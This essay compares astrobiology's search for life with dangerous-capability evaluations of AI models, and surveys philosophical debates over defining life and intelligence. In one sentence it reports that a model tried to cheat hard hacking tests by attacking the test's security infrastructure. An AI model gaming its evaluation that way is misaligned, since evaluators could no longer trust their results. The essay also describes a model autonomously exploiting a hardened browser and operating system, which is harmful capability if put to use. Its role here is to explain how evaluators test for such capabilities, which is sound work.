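# Detecting dangerous AI capability without defining intelligence: lessons from the search for life

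## Background: searching for life and testing AI for dangerous abilities

Astrobiology is the study of life in the universe, including the search for it on other planets. Dangerous-capability evaluation is a much newer field that tests AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Researchers in the two fields rarely meet, but both have to recognise what they are looking for from a handful of measurements, without an agreed definition of life or intelligence.

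Two documents written fifty years apart show how researchers test for life without defining life, and for dangerous AI abilities without defining intelligence. *The Viking Mission search for life on Mars* (Klein, Lederberg and colleagues, 1976), published in July 1976 shortly before the first landing, described what NASA's two Viking landers would do with Martian soil. In one experiment, the lander would seal a pinch of soil in a chamber of Martian air, add carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide made with radioactive carbon, and shine a lamp on it for five days. It would then flush out the gas, bake the soil at 625 °C and trap any organic vapour released. Radioactive vapour would mean that something in the soil had turned the gas into organic matter, as plants do on Earth. The team wrote in advance that a radioactive peak would be "presumptive evidence for biological activity", and that a control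 run would follow on soil sterilised for three hours at 160 °C.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes a comparable decision about a language model called Astra. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had already defined a level of hacking ability that it calls Critical. Roughly, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them with nobody guiding each step. OpenAI tested Astra on hacking tasks and concluded that the model had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

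The Viking team and OpenAI each worked from an operational criterion instead of first defining life or intelligence. An operational criterion is a rule, fixed before a test, that specifies which observable result will count as a detection. Viking's rule was more specific because it named an instrument reading, whereas OpenAI's describes a kind of feat. OpenAI reached its verdict by weighing several results together, and no single score would have decided it. Few published works compare the two fields, so most parallels between them, including this one, are inferences from what each field has written about itself.

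### Sixty years of looking for life

Twelve years before Viking landed, NASA asked the National Academy of Sciences whether Mars was worth exploring for biology. The resulting report, *Biology and the Exploration of Mars* (1966), said that finding evidence of life requires understanding its nature, but conceded that "a concise definition is elusive". It still recommended exploring Mars, and gave this the highest scientific priority in the American space programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* says there are perhaps thousands of competing definitions and still no consensus in sight. Researchers use working definitions to guide research for now, without claiming to state what life really is. NASA's working definition is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution".

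In 1976 the Viking landers ran three biology experiments on Mars. One gave a positive result that did not fit with the others, and scientists judged the outcome inconclusive. In 1996 NASA scientists reported structures resembling bacteria in ALH84001, a meteorite from Mars. Most researchers came to doubt the claim, but it helped make astrobiology a science of its own. Astronomers now also use the James Webb Space Telescope to search the atmospheres of exoplanets (planets around other stars) for gases that living things might have made. Other researchers want to find life that does not resemble Earth's. The National Academies' *An Astrobiology Strategy for the Search for Life in the Universe* (2019) advised NASA to support work on agnostic biosignatures, which are signs of life that can be used without assuming it has the same chemistry as life on Earth.

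### Biosignatures, and two ways to misread them

A biosignature is an observable feature that may be evidence of present or past life. Similarly, a hot cup of tea in an apparently empty house is evidence that someone is or was recently there, but only because tea is so unlikely to be made without a person. According to the National Academies, the significance of a biosignature depends partly on how unlikely it is that non-biological processes produced it.

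Methane, for example, survives only about 12 years in Earth's atmosphere before reactions driven by sunlight destroy it, so something must keep supplying it. Microbes supply more than sixty times as much as reactions between water and rock are thought to. In December 1990, the Galileo spacecraft flew past Earth on its way to Jupiter and detected methane and oxygen together, along with light reflected from vegetation and narrow-band radio signals. The flyby tested the method on a planet known to have life, and the test went well. The National Academies call these findings, taken together, strongly suggestive of life, but grant that non-living processes might explain some of them.

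An older, stricter definition of a biosignature is a feature whose origin specifically requires a biological agent. This definition is hard to apply because researchers would have to rule out every non-living explanation before using the word, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they can't be sure they have thought of them all. The looser definition lets researchers identify a candidate first and then debate whether life produced it.

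A false positive is a signal taken for a detection when the thing sought is absent. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, the alarm is a false positive and the toast is a confounder, meaning something other than the thing sought that can produce the same signal. The Viking team knew that ultraviolet light can turn carbon monoxide into organic compounds with no organism present, so the designers fitted the lamp with a filter to remove the shorter ultraviolet wavelengths. Unforeseen confounders are harder to deal with. Some fifteen years after the mission, Klein wrote in *The Viking Biology Experiments* that unanticipated artefacts had appeared on Mars despite extensive testing before the flight.

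A false negative is a failure to detect something that is present. A pregnancy test taken too early can give one because the amount of hormone is still below the test's detection limit, the smallest amount it can register. The designers of the Viking experiment with the lamp knew that it could also give false negatives. When they ran it dry, under Martian conditions, it did not respond to soils from Earth that were full of microbes. It needed added water. A negative result on Mars would therefore have been weak evidence that the planet was lifeless. Klein and colleagues had two partial remedies. Controllers could order the lander to add water vapour, and the other two experiments rested on different assumptions about Martian biology, so one might detect life that another missed.

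### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions of tools, time and effort, whether or not it tends to do it. A locksmith with her picks and ten minutes can open her neighbour's front door, even if she never would. A system's propensity is what it tends to do when it has the opportunity, which can differ from what it is able to do. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting where they could cheat by attacking the security infrastructure around the task. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra, a much better hacker, never did.

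A capability evaluation starts from a feared harm. In Astra's case, the fear was that a criminal would use the model to break into systems that many people depend on, or that the model would do so with no criminal involved. Testing for this directly would risk causing the harm, so evaluators choose tasks that stand in for it. OpenAI used ExploitBench, a set of problems in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and Astra scored 100%.

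A perfect score on an existing test can mean that the model saw the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

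On 7 August, with early results in hand, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September it had concluded that the model had reached that level. In the meantime it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections against misuse, and it planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced hacking functions at first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release two days later. The positive finding thus brought conditions and a delay of some weeks. The company went public before it had a detection because it could not rule one out, whereas no astrobiologist would announce life on Mars on that basis.

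Such a test is most likely to go wrong in the step from the harm to the task. Evaluators use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Refusals can undermine it. On OpenAI's set of attempts to talk Astra into forbidden hacking help, the model refused 91.5% of requests. An evaluator who left the refusal training in place would record repeated failures without learning what the model could do, which would be a false negative. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. Elicitation has no clear stopping point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes one developer that regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what its model may do in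 real use.

Developers test their own models and have the fullest access to them, but they also have a stake in the results. OpenAI, for example, wrote the Critical threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. Government institutes and independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, provide a partial check. The best recent evidence of how capable models have become, at least in hacking, comes from one of these institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on a much harder simulated attack.

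Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security controls. Its builders planted no way in, so a model that gets through has found a route they did not intend. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose is to test whether models can discover and exploit such a route on their own. Both Astra models did so in every completed run, which for GPT-6.2 Astra meant all 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures their capability, not what a member of the public could get the released models to do.

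### Concept-based and capability-based criteria

A government or company can use two kinds of criteria to tell when an AI system has become dangerous. With a concept-based criterion, it asks whether the system is intelligent, or whether it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a machine that matches people across most kinds of mental work. With a capability-based criterion, it asks whether the system can do a specific task, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided. Planetary scientists can similarly ask whether a soil sample is alive, or whether it turns carbon dioxide into organic matter and stops doing so once they have baked it.

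The capability-based approach is now largely the standard one in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that limits on acceptable risk from the most advanced systems mostly take the form of capability thresholds. These are levels of capability, stated in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or further review. The approach is attractive because engineers who disagree about whether Astra is intelligent can still agree that it took over a browser. The Zero Energy result would likewise stand even if no language model thinks.

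A model can have a dangerous capability without causing harm, and capability thresholds usually do not specify an acceptable probability of harm. American aviation rules, by contrast, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds as a proxy for risk and object that they often neglect outside circumstances, such as who is likely to attack whom. They also think the thresholds are poorly suited to harms that do not show up in a model's performance, such as harms to fundamental rights.

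The concept-based approach also has an advantage. A list of stated capabilities covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include. If evaluators could establish that a system was generally intelligent, they would have reason to expect abilities they had never tested, much as a biologist who knew that a speck was alive would expect, even before checking for this, that it takes in energy. But that inference needs a good theory of intelligence, and without one the answer to "is it AGI?" depends on which definition the speaker prefers.

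The capability-based approach still needs definitions. Someone has to decide what counts as a well-protected system, and how much human help a model can get before an attack no longer counts as its own. These questions are narrower than what intelligence is, and security engineers can work them out by debating actual cases.

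## Why no definition of life has won agreement

Philosophers have tried to define life at least since Aristotle, and biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive. *The problem of defining life* (Abbott and Persson, 2026) reports an informal survey of 40 professional biologists at Lund University in Sweden, who split almost exactly in half. The two sides know the same facts about viruses but disagree about which ones matter. Most introductory textbooks say that viruses are not alive, because a virus has no metabolism (the chemistry by which an organism gets energy and material and uses them to maintain itself) and can't reproduce outside a host cell. Biologists who consider viruses alive give more weight to the fact that they reproduce and evolve.

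### What people mean by a definition

Some of the disagreement arises because people want different kinds of definition, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it goes away once they say which kind they mean. A dictionary definition, for example, reports how people use a word. It is little help in recognizing life on another planet, because people have formed their usage around the living things they already know.

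A stipulation sets what a word will mean. In Euclid's geometry, a triangle is a plane figure enclosed by three straight lines, and this definition holds even though nobody has ever drawn a perfectly straight line. Someone could likewise stipulate that "life" means carbon-based things that reproduce. That would rule out silicon-based life by definition, so a researcher who thought such life possible would reject the definition.

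Philosophers often want a stricter definition, with conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for the word to apply. The standard example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried human male. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, point out that a two-year-old boy meets this definition, and that adding "adult" only raises the question of when adulthood begins. People can tolerate this vagueness, but a single clear counterexample shows that the conditions are wrong.

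It does less harm to a working definition such as NASA's. An operational definition defines a word by something a researcher can do or observe, so that two laboratories can check whether they have the same thing. People often call NASA's definition operational too, but unlike Viking's rule about a radioactive peak, it mentions no measurement.

"Water is H₂O" is a discovery, though it also looks like a definition. It began as a conjecture about what water consists of, and experiments could have refuted it. Philosophers call such a statement a theoretical identity. It describes the substance but doesn't capture the everyday meaning of "water", since what people call water in a river or an ocean contains other substances besides H₂O.

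### Fire, crystals and mules

Most critics treat a proposed definition of life as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions and look for a counterexample. If life is anything with a metabolism, a candle flame seems to qualify, because it takes in wax and oxygen, gives off waste gases, and keeps its shape while the molecules in it change from moment to moment. Definitions drawn from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, have the same problem with crystals. A growing crystal builds up order and passes heat to its surroundings, but nobody thinks it is alive.

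Cleland and Chyba argue that anyone who defends the metabolic definition by calling fire an unimportant exception is relying on some further test for life that the definition leaves out.

The most popular further test is Darwinian evolution. NASA's working definition of life is a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. It came from a panel the agency organised in 1992, and the biochemist Gerald Joyce published it in 1994. Darwinian evolution happens when things copy themselves with small differences that later copies inherit, and the variants that are better at surviving and copying themselves become more common. This test excludes fire because, although one flame can light another, the new flame inherits nothing from the old one that would make it better at burning.

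The word "chemical" in Joyce's definition rules out computer programs. In the early 1990s Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer world in which programs copy themselves with changes and compete for memory. Machery (2011) reports in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* that Ray proposed that these programs were living creatures. If the programs evolve, and sustain themselves as well as organisms do, only the word "chemical" excludes them, and people who think software could be alive have no reason to accept it.

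Mules are a harder problem for a definition of life based on evolution. A mule is plainly alive, but it is sterile and can't pass anything on. A lone rabbit can't evolve either, because evolution happens to populations over time, as Parke (2020) explains in *Dimensions of life definitions*. Defenders of the definition can reply that it describes life as a whole, and that a mule is a "living entity" because evolving populations produced it. Cleland and Chyba suspect that this distinction is an ad hoc device to protect the definition. That seems a little harsh, since biologists had good reasons to attribute evolution to populations long before anyone raised the case of the mule. But a definition that applies only to populations doesn't settle whether a particular cell is alive, and a lander on Mars would probably find a few cells, or traces of them.

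Two further counterexamples concern life that may never have existed. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that the earliest cells had proteins and a metabolism but no genes. They would have reproduced by making rough copies of themselves, and Darwinian evolution would have begun only later, when nucleic acids such as DNA made exact copying possible. Few researchers on the origin of life favour this account, but if it is right, Joyce's definition excludes the first living things on Earth. Cleland and Chyba also consider a world of naked RNA molecules, each both gene and body. A change to such a molecule during its existence could pass directly to its copies, which would allow some evolution of the kind Lamarck proposed before Darwin. Cleland and Chyba think that explorers who found organisms that evolved in some non-Darwinian way would be unlikely to declare them lifeless because of a definition.

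The definition is also hard to apply in practice. A lander might find a microbe in an instant, but its controllers would have to watch for generations to see evolution, and nobody knows how long a Martian generation lasts or what conditions it would need. Cleland and Chyba don't think this refutes the definition, because something can be true of life and still be hard to test, and somebody may yet find a quicker test. Their reply is fair if the aim is to say what life is, but for someone choosing instruments for a spacecraft, the waiting time matters far more than whether mules fit the definition.

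Even the opening words of the definition are unclear. Knuuttila and Loettgers note in *What are definitions of life good for?* (2017) that biologists understand Darwinian evolution well but have no comparable understanding of "self-sustaining". A tapeworm depends on its host for food. If it still counts as self-sustaining, it is hard to see why a virus doesn't.

### Cleland and Chyba's argument

Cleland, a philosopher, and Chyba, a planetary scientist, argue that no new proposal, however clever, can end disputes like these yet. In their view, a definition analyses a concept that people already have. An English speaker can work out what a bachelor is without examining any bachelors, because people invented the category and there is nothing more to being a bachelor than the features by which they recognise one.

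Some categories are natural kinds, in which nature rather than human convention settles what belongs. Members of a natural kind share a nature that may not show on the surface, so a thing can have all the familiar features and still not belong. For example, people long used the word "jade" for what turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They learned this from chemical analysis and microscopes, and could not have learned it by thinking about the concept of jade.

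Cleland and Chyba then compare biology today with the study of water before molecular theory. Anyone trying to define water then could only list its recognisable features, such as being wet, odourless, tasteless and thirst-quenching. Different people would have listed different features, and another liquid might have fitted the description. Alchemists called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or "strong water". Once chemists understood molecules, they could explain why ice and steam are both water and nitric acid isn't, and they no longer needed to argue about which features were essential.

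Life may be a natural kind too. If it is, a list such as metabolism, growth and reproduction is like the old list for water, and people will keep disagreeing about it until someone has a general theory of living systems that explains why they have these features. Nobody has such a theory, and it is hard to construct one because all known organisms descend from a common ancestor. Every cell on Earth stores its genetic information in DNA, for instance, but biologists can't tell whether life requires DNA or the ancestor just happened to use it. Cleland and Chyba conclude that a definition is premature, and that the best way forward is to try to make living systems in the laboratory and to look for life beyond Earth.

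They concede that life may not be a natural kind, in which case, they write, how to define it will always be a matter of linguistic choice. They also admit that nobody can be certain a theory of life is possible until one exists. The concession is brief but important, because if "life" is a word like "bachelor", astrobiologists could agree on a definition now and further research would never show that they had chosen wrongly.

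### How far the comparison with water goes

Knuuttila and Loettgers object that people who define life today use ideas from theories in chemistry, physics and biology, such as natural selection and the flow of energy through a system, whereas someone listing the visible features of water does not. This is true, but it only partly weakens the argument, because biologists worked out much of their theory by studying life on Earth. Similarly, a chemist who had only ever studied seawater might have a detailed theory of it and still believe that salt was essential to water.

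The assumption that life is a natural kind is easier to attack. An atom of gold always has 79 protons, so chemists can say exactly what gold is. Biological categories are rarely so tidy. Lions and tigers, for example, can interbreed, and some of their female offspring are fertile, so they might count as a single species on one common definition. Biologists still treat them as two because they look different, live on different continents in different habitats, and have different social lives. Abbott and Persson explain that many biologists now accept several definitions of a species and choose between them according to the question they are studying. "Life" could also need different definitions for different questions.

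More knowledge doesn't always resolve the disagreement. Abbott and Persson describe a hypothesis that viruses descend from bacteria or other parasites that lived inside cells, gradually lost genes and came to depend on their hosts. If biologists proved this, they would still disagree about whether viruses are alive, and they would also face the question of whether living things can evolve into non-living ones.

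In *Life is hard*, the philosopher Kelly Smith (2016) rejects the comparison with early chemistry as unfair and historically inaccurate. Smith proposes a better parallel in planetary science before the discovery of planets around other stars, when astronomers had only one planetary system to study, just as biologists have one family of organisms. The first confirmed exoplanets, found in 1992, orbited a pulsar, the collapsed remnant of an exploded star, yet astronomers had no difficulty recognising them as planets. The example is encouraging, but planets are easy to recognise. An object's mass and orbit give an astronomer most of the information needed to identify it as a planet, whereas nobody can name two measurements that would do the same for life.

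Cleland (2022), in *Why the term ‘life’ is important to research in astrobiology*, has since limited the comparison too, but for the opposite reason. Cleland says that water is not a good analogy because scientists understand life so much less well. Water is not a perfectly neat case either. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron, and is harmful to drink in large quantities. Cleland suggests that if differences between forms of the same element mattered this much throughout chemistry, chemists would probably have ended up with a different periodic table. Even a theory that has settled an argument about definitions may need revising later.

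### Machery's dilemma: impossible or pointless

Cleland and Chyba have some hope of a precise account of life once there is a theory of it. The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks attempts to define life will fail even if people wait for such a theory. He thinks people who try to define life must mean either the everyday concept, which nobody can define, or a scientific concept, which there is no point in defining.

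Machery notices that scientists switch between everyday and scientific concepts of life. Mules aren't alive under the Darwinian concept, so a critic who cites them against the Darwinian definition must be using another concept. The objection works only if both sides share that concept, which has to be the everyday one. Machery makes this complaint about Cleland and Chyba, who use everyday intuitions to reject definitions and then recommend finding the nature of life by experiment.

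Psychologists have good evidence that everyday concepts are not definitions. People classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones. For example, they are quicker to call a robin a bird than to call a penguin one, which would be surprising if they were checking a definition that both birds meet. Another experiment tested whether people take longer to process "murder" than "kill", as they should if they understand "murder" as killing plus some further conditions. The researchers found no difference. Psychologists disagree about whether people instead compare a new thing with a typical case, compare it with remembered examples, or look for the category that best explains its features. None of these theories requires an object to have any particular feature for people to judge it alive.

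A definition might still match people's judgments about what is alive if we discard the ones that don't fit. Machery replies that there are many ways to choose which judgments to discard, and each would lead to a different definition.

Scientific concepts have a different problem, which Machery calls an embarrassment of riches. The Darwinian definition is convenient for a chemist making artificial cells, who can watch whether they evolve in the laboratory, but inconvenient on Mars. People who study the origin of life want a definition loose enough to cover the simplest early systems. Researchers who build artificial life in computers need a strict one, because critics would say that programs meeting only a loose definition weren't really alive. Each field may eventually agree on a definition, but Machery sees no reason why they should all agree on the same one.

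Combining the different fields' definitions doesn't work. If something must meet all of them to count as alive, the only things that qualify may be those nobody doubted, such as dogs and oak trees. If meeting any one is enough, the result is another definition, looser than the rest and no better justified. Choosing the definition closest to everyday usage doesn't help with borderline cases, where people need help, because everyday usage is unclear about them. Showing that living things form a natural kind wouldn't be enough either. Machery doubts that they form only one, because there is rarely just one useful way to sort things in nature.

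The claim about the everyday concept is convincing, but whether scientific definitions are pointless depends on their purpose. Machery shows that no single definition is likely to serve astrobiology, artificial life and ethics at once. Machery is sympathetic to the suggestion that each field should use its own, but insists that this gives up on finding out what life is. People planning a mission to Mars don't lose much by leaving that question open.

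### What researchers use definitions for

Several philosophers have replied that Cleland, Chyba and Machery set the standard too high. Smith points out that philosophers themselves dispute the ideal of necessary and sufficient conditions, so it is strange to hold biologists to it. Bich and Green (2016), in *Is defining life pointless?*, argue for examining what definitions do in different kinds of research. They defend operational definitions, whose conditions researchers can build, manipulate and test in the laboratory. Even a faulty definition can be useful, as an experiment that Machery mentions shows. Chemists who were making molecules that copy themselves, as DNA does, adopted Joyce's definition and concluded that their molecules ought to multiply exponentially, because Darwinian selection appears to require it. The definition gave them a specific goal, and the counterexample of mules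 did not affect their work.

Knuuttila and Loettgers think that operational definitions aren't enough, because much of astrobiology happens outside the laboratory. They see NASA's definition mainly as an aid to communication. Chemists, geologists and biologists each understand its term "self-sustaining" differently, but the term is vague enough that they can all use it to relate their work to one another's. Astronomers who study exoplanets use a much more minimal kind of definition, which Knuuttila and Loettgers call diagnostic. These astronomers assume that living things have a metabolism that gives off gases, and they look for those gases.

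Vagueness that helps researchers work together becomes a drawback when they have to decide whether they have found life. In 2018 NASA announced that researchers had found organic molecules in Martian rock about 3.5 billion years old, and newspapers reported it as a step forward in the search for life. Parke observes that the discovery has no straightforward connection with NASA's definition of life, which doesn't mention organic molecules. It was encouraging because the scientists also assumed that Martian life would be chemically similar to life on Earth. Many scientists had likewise taken Viking's failure to detect organic matter to mean that there was no life, and so applied a chemical definition that nobody had formally adopted.

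Smith's most practical argument is that criticizing scientists for defining life can lead to hidden assumptions of this kind. Scientists will go on using definitions of life whatever philosophers tell them, and if critics scold them for it, they will stop stating their definitions openly, where others could examine them. Cowing (2025), in *Reflections on Keywords*, doubts that defining life is much use but accepts that scientists have to specify what they are trying to make in the laboratory or find with a spacecraft.

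Cleland proposes searching with "tentative criteria" instead of a definition. Parke thinks many scientists already do something close to this, and calls most so-called definitions of life working characterisations. The remaining disagreement between Smith and Cleland is largely about how scientists behave. Cleland fears that they will come to believe in their definitions and overlook unfamiliar life, while Smith fears that they will do the same with assumptions they never wrote down. The Viking episode supports Smith's view, because the chemical assumption influenced the search even though nobody had stated it.

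Anyone writing a working characterisation of life must still decide whether to describe what life consists of, such as linked reactions between carbon compounds, or only what it does. "Self-reproduction with variation", for instance, could apply to a bacterium, a silicon-based organism or a computer program. Parke notes that purely functional descriptions leave more room for unfamiliar life but give less guidance about what to look for. The writer must also decide whether to treat life as a matter of degree. A team that does so could report finding something partway between chemistry and life, as must once have existed on Earth, rather than having to answer yes or no.

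### Whether astrobiology needs the word at all

Astrobiologists seem to face a circular problem. They need a second example of life, unrelated to life on Earth, to learn what all life has in common, but they seem to need that knowledge to recognise a second example. Cleland proposes looking for anomalies, which resemble life in some respects but are neither clearly living nor clearly non-living. They might be on Earth. Cleland has suggested searching for a "shadow biosphere" of microbes that arose separately from all other organisms and that biologists have missed because their tests are designed to detect familiar molecules.

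The astrobiologist Jan Spacek would stop asking whether things are alive. In *Null hypothesis*, Spacek (2021) proposed as a starting assumption that "life" exists only as a concept, and that a theory of life would be about as useful as a theory of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Cleland (2022) replied in *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term ‘life’* by appealing to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, who argued that nobody can define the word for a natural kind. Scientists still find such words, including "water", useful. Spacek (2022) answered in *Why the term ‘life’ is useless in astrobiology* that the scholars who defend the term disagree about what it means.

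Cleland's better argument for keeping the word "life" doesn't depend on life being a natural kind. If astrobiologists dropped the word and used only the terms of present-day biochemistry, they would be assuming that present-day biochemistry covers everything they might find. Biochemists have already made genetic molecules with non-standard building blocks and proteins from unusual sets of amino acids, so life on Earth may well be unrepresentative. With the general word, an astrobiologist who finds something strange on Saturn's moon Titan can at least ask whether it is a new form of life.

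Cleland did not persuade Spacek. In *Spacek vs. Cleland* (2024), an account of a visit from Cleland, Spacek says that researchers should describe exactly what they were looking for and what they found, and leave philosophers to argue about the label. Spacek still uses the word "life" as a convenient shorthand, as people call tomatoes vegetables while knowing that they are fruits. Both nevertheless advise astrobiologists to look for anomalies, though Cleland hopes that enough of them will eventually make a theory of life possible, and Spacek doesn't think the search needs one.

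To spot an anomaly, researchers have to know what a lifeless planet would be like, which they can work out from geology and chemistry without defining life. But planets have many unexplained features, and no mission can investigate them all. The astrobiologist Janusz Petkowski, commenting on Spacek's account, agrees that researchers can search for life without defining it, and suggests looking for oddities such as a collection of fatty acids that seems carefully selected. He also says that life requires complex chemistry and could not consist of hydrocarbons alone. This is a good reason to examine some anomalies before others, but it is also an assumption about what life is.

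## Definitions of intelligence, and whether the same argument applies to them

Computer scientists disagree about how to define intelligence, as biologists do about life. Two imaginary systems help to compare the proposed definitions. One is a hacking system that breaks into company networks better than any person but can do nothing else. The other is a generalist that does every kind of mental work, including hacking, about as well as an average member of each profession. A risk assessor should worry about both. The hacking system could do great damage immediately. A single copy of the generalist is about as dangerous as an ordinary employee, but its owner could run thousands of copies.

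### Two mathematical definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed informal definitions by psychologists and computer scientists and settled on the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, the system being tested, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. An environment, μ, could be a game of chess or a guessing game with coins. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total reward can't exceed 1, and E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.

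The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight given to each environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a list of a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of ten bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of twenty bits has a weight of about a millionth.

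Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard the simple guess as the intelligent one, and chose the weights so that agents that guess this way do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

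Nobody can calculate Υ, because there is no general way to calculate K. To prove that a program is the shortest, someone would have to check that every shorter program produces something else. Some of those programs run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating programs at random and testing the agent in the environments they describe. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that turning this into a practical test isn't straightforward. The result also depends somewhat on the programming language used to measure complexity, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents.

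Even an exact score would mislead a risk assessor about the hacking system. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar case, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. It earns a very high reward at chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. It therefore scores lower than a very simple program that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one. If the shortest description of a company network takes a thousand bits, perfect hacking adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score, which is negligible. The generalist would score far higher. A low score is therefore no reason to think a system is safe, although a very high score would be a good reason for alarm, since the agent would have to do well in most simple environments and many complex ones.

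Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Suppose two people who know equally little about cards learn a new card game, and both end up playing equally well. The more intelligent one is the one who needed less practice. Chollet's formula averages over many tasks and over the different courses of training a system might receive. In outline, each task contributes:

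value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much the person measuring cares about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of a good solution that is still missing after combining the simplest program that did perfectly in training with what the system contained at the start. If that program also works in the final test, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training.

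For example, suppose two learners both start with priors of 0.1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.5, the last part of the formula comes to 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 for the quick learner and 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 for the slow one. Chollet measures these quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. The formula guided the design of ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees about three worked examples on coloured grids and must infer the rule.

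Chollet writes that "high skill is not high intelligence". On his measure, the hacking system would get a very low score if its makers built its skills in from the start. The generalist's score could be high or low, depending on how much training it needed to become average. An assessor would therefore learn little from these scores about what either system can do today, but might learn something about what it could do next year. A system that hacks poorly but learns from a few examples could soon become good at it, so evaluators should test it again sooner.

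Chollet says that other definitions may be valid in other contexts. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence is just learning efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

### Two definitions that compare AI with people

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI" in *Position*. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and decided to judge systems by what they accomplish, regardless of how they do it. A system therefore doesn't have to be conscious to count as AGI. It must be able to learn new skills, but it doesn't have to perform physical tasks.

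The grid classifies systems by performance and generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks. The examples in the last column are the team's own and date from September 2023, so they don't describe today's models.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online services where people do the tasks |
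| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

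A general system is rated at a given level only if it performs at that level on most mental tasks. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have criticised the division into narrow and general as too crude and proposed five levels of generality instead. Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), lists the mental abilities that an AGI should match.

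On this grid, the hacking system is a Superhuman Narrow AI and the generalist is a Competent AGI. An assessor would see that the hacking system is better than any person at something, which the two mathematical scores don't show. But AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish are in the same cell, so the assessor still has to find out what the system is good at.

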